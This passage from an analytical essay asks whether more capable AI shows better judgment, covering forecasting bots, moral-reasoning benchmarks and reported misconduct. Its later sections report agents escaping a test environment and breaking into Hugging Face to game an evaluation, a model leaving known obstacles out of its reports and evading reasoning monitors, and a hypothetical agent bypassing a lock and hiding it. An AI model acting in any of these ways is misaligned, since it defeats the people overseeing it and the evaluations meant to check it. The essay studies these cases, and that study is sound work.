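Some of the improvement comes from the software people build around the models. In spring 2026, Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own, all with the same prompt, to compare their models. The bot using GPT-5.1 scored highest against the others, at 11.3 points per question. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 and the older o3 8.5, though the margins of error overlap. None of these simple bots reached the top ten of the main tournament, although a similar one had won in early 2025. The 2026 winner ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined repeated forecasts.

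However, Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot he built, which won the Metaculus Cup. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Much of his bot's skill therefore probably came from models that anyone can use.

That skill may not be judgment in the ordinary sense. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues that AI systems generally have worse judgment than people but need less of it. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do a week's research in half an hour, and Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a similar point about questions on weather, sports and finance,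 where access to data can matter more than insight.

Making a decision also requires conditional forecasts, because expected utility depends on the chance of each outcome *given an action*. An investor deciding whether to refinance his house needs to know what would happen if he did, and a good forecast of next year's house prices answers only part of that question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 and found them significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think AI systems still trail superforecasters on conditional questions.

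A system still has to act on what it predicts. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on the football World Cup. In 24% of their bets, the agents went against the outcome that their own reasoning most supported. Such a bet can be sensible, since a team with a 30% chance of winning is a good bet if the odds imply only 10%. But Stair AI also calculated that 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own probabilities. These figures come from a press release and need independent confirmation, but they suggest that machines can make poor choices despite accurate beliefs, as people like EVR do.

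### Moral reasoning in writing

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) tests moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas, and 53 experts in moral philosophy listed what a good analysis of each should include or avoid. In some dilemmas, a person wants advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others, the model is asked to play an agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Both kinds measure only what a model writes, because even in the medicine case it has no real rules to break or medicine to send.

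Chiu and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its results on mathematics, coding and science tests reliably predicted how well it would do. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that the test was underrating models. They compared models' ordinary answers on 100 of the dilemmas with a second task, in which each model wrote its own list of what a good analysis should include, as the experts had done. An automated judge then checked how much of the experts' list each response covered:

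| | Ordinary answer | List of considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 68 to 72 | 84 to 89 |
| Four small models | 54 to 58 | 81 to 86 |

The frontier models wrote clearly better answers than the small ones, but they were hardly better at listing the relevant considerations. A small model can apparently identify a patient's consent as relevant and then leave it out of its advice. The listing task may be too easy, because a model that writes down 20 considerations has 20 chances to match the experts. Newer models didn't always do better either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the three frontier models, gave the highest-scoring ordinary answers.

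Zhu and Lazar also attribute some of the low scores to the experts' lists of criteria. They judged 44% of the criteria too specific by the benchmark's own rules, and when they rewrote those criteria, the models' average score rose by 18.4 points. They conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than earlier studies suggested.

A model can reason well about a moral question and still make a choice that doesn't match its reasoning. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations by stage of moral development, with appeals to principle ranked above appeals to reward and punishment. Some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. The paper suggests that safety training teaches models to sound morally mature without the development that normally produces such reasoning in people, which it calls "moral ventriloquism". This is still a hypothesis, and the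 choices were again answers to written dilemmas.

Judgment also includes knowing when to change one's mind. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how easily arguments sway models deciding legal questions. Among the commercial models, larger versions were mostly harder to persuade than smaller ones from the same family. But the model hardest to persuade was a very small version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Resistance to persuasion alone doesn't show good judgment, because a model can also resist arguments by failing to consider them.

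### How models behave when they act

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying more to learn how the evaluation was scored than to steal the answers.

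OpenAI later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI said it wanted more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

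OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. According to the company's safety report, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was the first model OpenAI had released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But it behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, or whether a model acts as its developers intend. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

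The new model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Zvi argues that similar scores may therefore hide a decline, because tests become more misleading as models get better at spotting them. The scores can't confirm or rule this out. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its scores are not evidence of good judgment.

Companies also publish overall risk ratings, which are even harder to interpret as measures of judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic rates the expected harm from known misalignment as low and considers it very unlikely that it has missed severe, pervasive misalignment. But it also relies on safeguards to limit the damage, so better monitoring can improve a rating even if the model behaves no better. The report lists as limitations that models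 may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

On November 24, the news site Axios reported that staff at both companies were finding some unreleased models more capable and harder to control. In safety tests, some had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people, but the IBTimes UK and Exame accounts of its report include no rates of misconduct, so we can't tell how much worse these models are than earlier ones.

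### Three explanations for misconduct

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up its website by noon. A lock is meant to keep the agent from changing the payment system, but the agent bypasses the lock and changes the system anyway.

The agent may have poor judgment. Perhaps it mistook the lock for a technical fault, or assumed the company would approve. It would then have been clever enough to defeat the lock but not sensible enough to leave it alone, which would count against the optimists' claim that capability brings good judgment. The mistake would also be weak evidence against the pessimists' idea of a coherent maximizer, because such a mistake need not serve any goal.

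Or the agent may know that the lock is deliberate and care only about finishing the job. Training can produce such an agent if it rewards the wrong thing, as with the sales assistant rewarded for every signature. This possibility is a bigger problem for optimists, because a more capable agent will pursue the wrong goal more effectively. It only partly supports pessimists, because an agent that will do anything to finish today's task may pursue a different aim tomorrow, so it need not have one fixed scale of value.

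Older models may also have had the same judgment and goals but been unable to get past the lock. Imagine that an older model tries to get around 2% of the locks it meets and succeeds in 5% of its attempts, while a newer one tries only 1% but succeeds 60% of the time. The older model gets past 1 lock in 1,000 and the newer one gets past 6. Breaches would rise sixfold even though the newer model was half as likely to attempt one. Such a rise would be weak evidence for or against either inference, but the company would still have more breaches to deal with.

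Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the agent, in a different conversation, whether the company would want it to bypass the lock. If it says yes, it probably has poor judgment. If it says no but bypasses the lock anyway and hides what it did, a wrong goal is more likely, since an agent that saw nothing wrong would have no reason to hide it. To check whether opportunity explains the increase, they could give older models a lock that is easy to open and count how often they try to bypass it.

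The known cases support different conclusions. GPT-6.2 Astra left out obstacles that it knew about, so ignorance can't be the explanation, and its training may have rewarded reports that sounded successful. The Hugging Face agents' interest in how the test was scored suggests that they were pursuing a high score, but breaking into another company was a reckless way to get one. An agent with long-term plans would have had good reason to avoid an attack likely to attract attention, so these agents may have had both a wrong goal and poor judgment. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because clumsy misconduct is easier to discover than careful misconduct.

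Even a clear improvement in conduct wouldn't show that greater capability caused it, because a company may change the model's size, the rewards used in training and the safety training all at once. OpenAI, for example, noticed that its GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and adjusted when they refuse. Any resulting improvement in the released models' refusals would come from that adjustment rather than from greater capability. To measure the effect of capability, a developer would have to give a smaller and a larger model the same safety training, then test both with the same tools, permissions and safeguards.
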